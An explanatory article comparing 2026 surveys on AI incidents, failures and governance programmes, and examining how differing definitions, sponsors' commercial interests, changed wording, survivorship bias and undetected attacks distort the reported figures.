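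An AI incident that reaches senior leaders doesn't always lead to a change in governance policy. In September 2026, the research company Censuswide polled 3,221 executives for IBM, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports that four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those organizations, 40% changed their AI governance policy in response. The others may have ignored the problem or fixed the system without needing a new policy.

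Researchers poll developers much more often than they directly observe what developers do. In one direct study, Taraghi and colleagues counted the tuning methods used on Hugging Face, but the count could not show whether developers tested the resulting models. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues say they are now working on direct audits of deployed agents.

### What counts as a failure

BSI's *Human by Design* (November 2026) repeats the main result of its October study of AI failures, that 75% of organizations had experienced an AI failure in the past year and only 38% had a governance program for AI. BSI also describes a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries or regions, but does not say that the 75% comes from it. BSI does not define "failure" in the report. The word could cover anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to a shutdown of a whole department, so the figure is little help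 in estimating how many fine-tuned models failed under distribution shift or attack.

The definition of an incident matters, and other polls use different ones. IRONSCALES (2026), an email security company, asked about security incidents related to AI agents. Business Today's *AI governance gap* (2026) covers a poll by Sprinto that counted only "major" incidents. The German press release *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* (2026) ("Only one company in ten is prepared for AI-assisted attacks") is about cyberattacks connected with AI, which need not target a company's own models.

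| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nordqvist, on IBM's poll | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leaders | About 80% |
| IRONSCALES | A security incident related to AI agents | 77% |
| BSI | An "AI failure" | 75% |
| Business Today, on Sprinto's poll | A "major" AI-related security incident | Nearly 33% |
| Grosse and colleagues | Someone circumventing an AI system | 17.3% |
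| German press release | A cyber incident connected with AI | About 17% |
| Grosse and colleagues | An attack on machine learning, with a description | 3.6% |

IBM's figure is higher than BSI's, even though it covers only incidents serious enough to reach the board, while BSI's covers failures of every kind. IBM's sample contained only large employers, which run more systems that can fail, and executives may have defined "incident" broadly. The 3.6% is the only figure in the table for which researchers checked a description of each event, and they still couldn't always tell an attack from an accident.

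Many of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problems they ask about. BSI certifies companies' management of AI, IBM sells software for governing it, and Sprinto and IRONSCALES sell compliance and security products. In Germany, TÜV-Verband's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reported that 84% of companies feared that AI agents would make wrong decisions based on false information. Alongside this result, the association, whose members test and certify products, called for compulsory independent testing of powerful AI. A commercial interest can influence which questions a sponsor asks and which answer becomes the headline, though it doesn't make the poll wrong. The academic work also has some commercial ties, since Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies helped fund the study of agents, and Microsoft employees conducted the 2020 interviews.

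Small changes in wording can also look like progress or decline. BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) found that 24% of business leaders had an AI governance program, but a BSI report from July 2026 says the 2025 research found that 47% of organizations were "using formal AI governance processes". The 38% in 2026 looks like a large improvement on the first figure but a decline from the second.

SecurityBrief UK reports BSI's 2025 finding that 29% of businesses had a framework for managing AI incidents. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that 47% had a formal process in the newer study. Mills's account is second-hand and wrongly says the EU's high-risk rules take effect in August 2026, so the rise needs confirmation from BSI's full results. The share may be much lower in Germany, where only about one company in ten had procedures specifically for AI-related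 security incidents, according to a Forsa survey reported in dpa-AFX's *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet* (2026).

### Failures that nobody reports

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues looked for teams whose agents had reached real users, and their interviews show that human review and restricted access are common among the systems that survived. Teams that limited their agents in the same ways and still failed had little chance of being included, a bias that a larger sample wouldn't remove. To find out how much these practices contributed to survival, researchers would also need to talk to teams that abandoned their agents.

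Unnoticed attacks also distort the surveys. If 20% of organizations suffered an attack on a model and a quarter of those noticed, only 5% could report one. If better monitoring helped half of the attacked organizations notice, the reported rate would double to 10% with no additional attacks. A company that starts looking for attacks may therefore appear less secure than a competitor that doesn't.

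Accidental failures can go unrecorded too. SecurityBrief UK reports that in BSI's 2025 research, only 32% of businesses had a process for logging errors and inaccuracies in AI. At the rest, an executive answering a survey would have to rely on memory and on the problems staff had chosen to mention.
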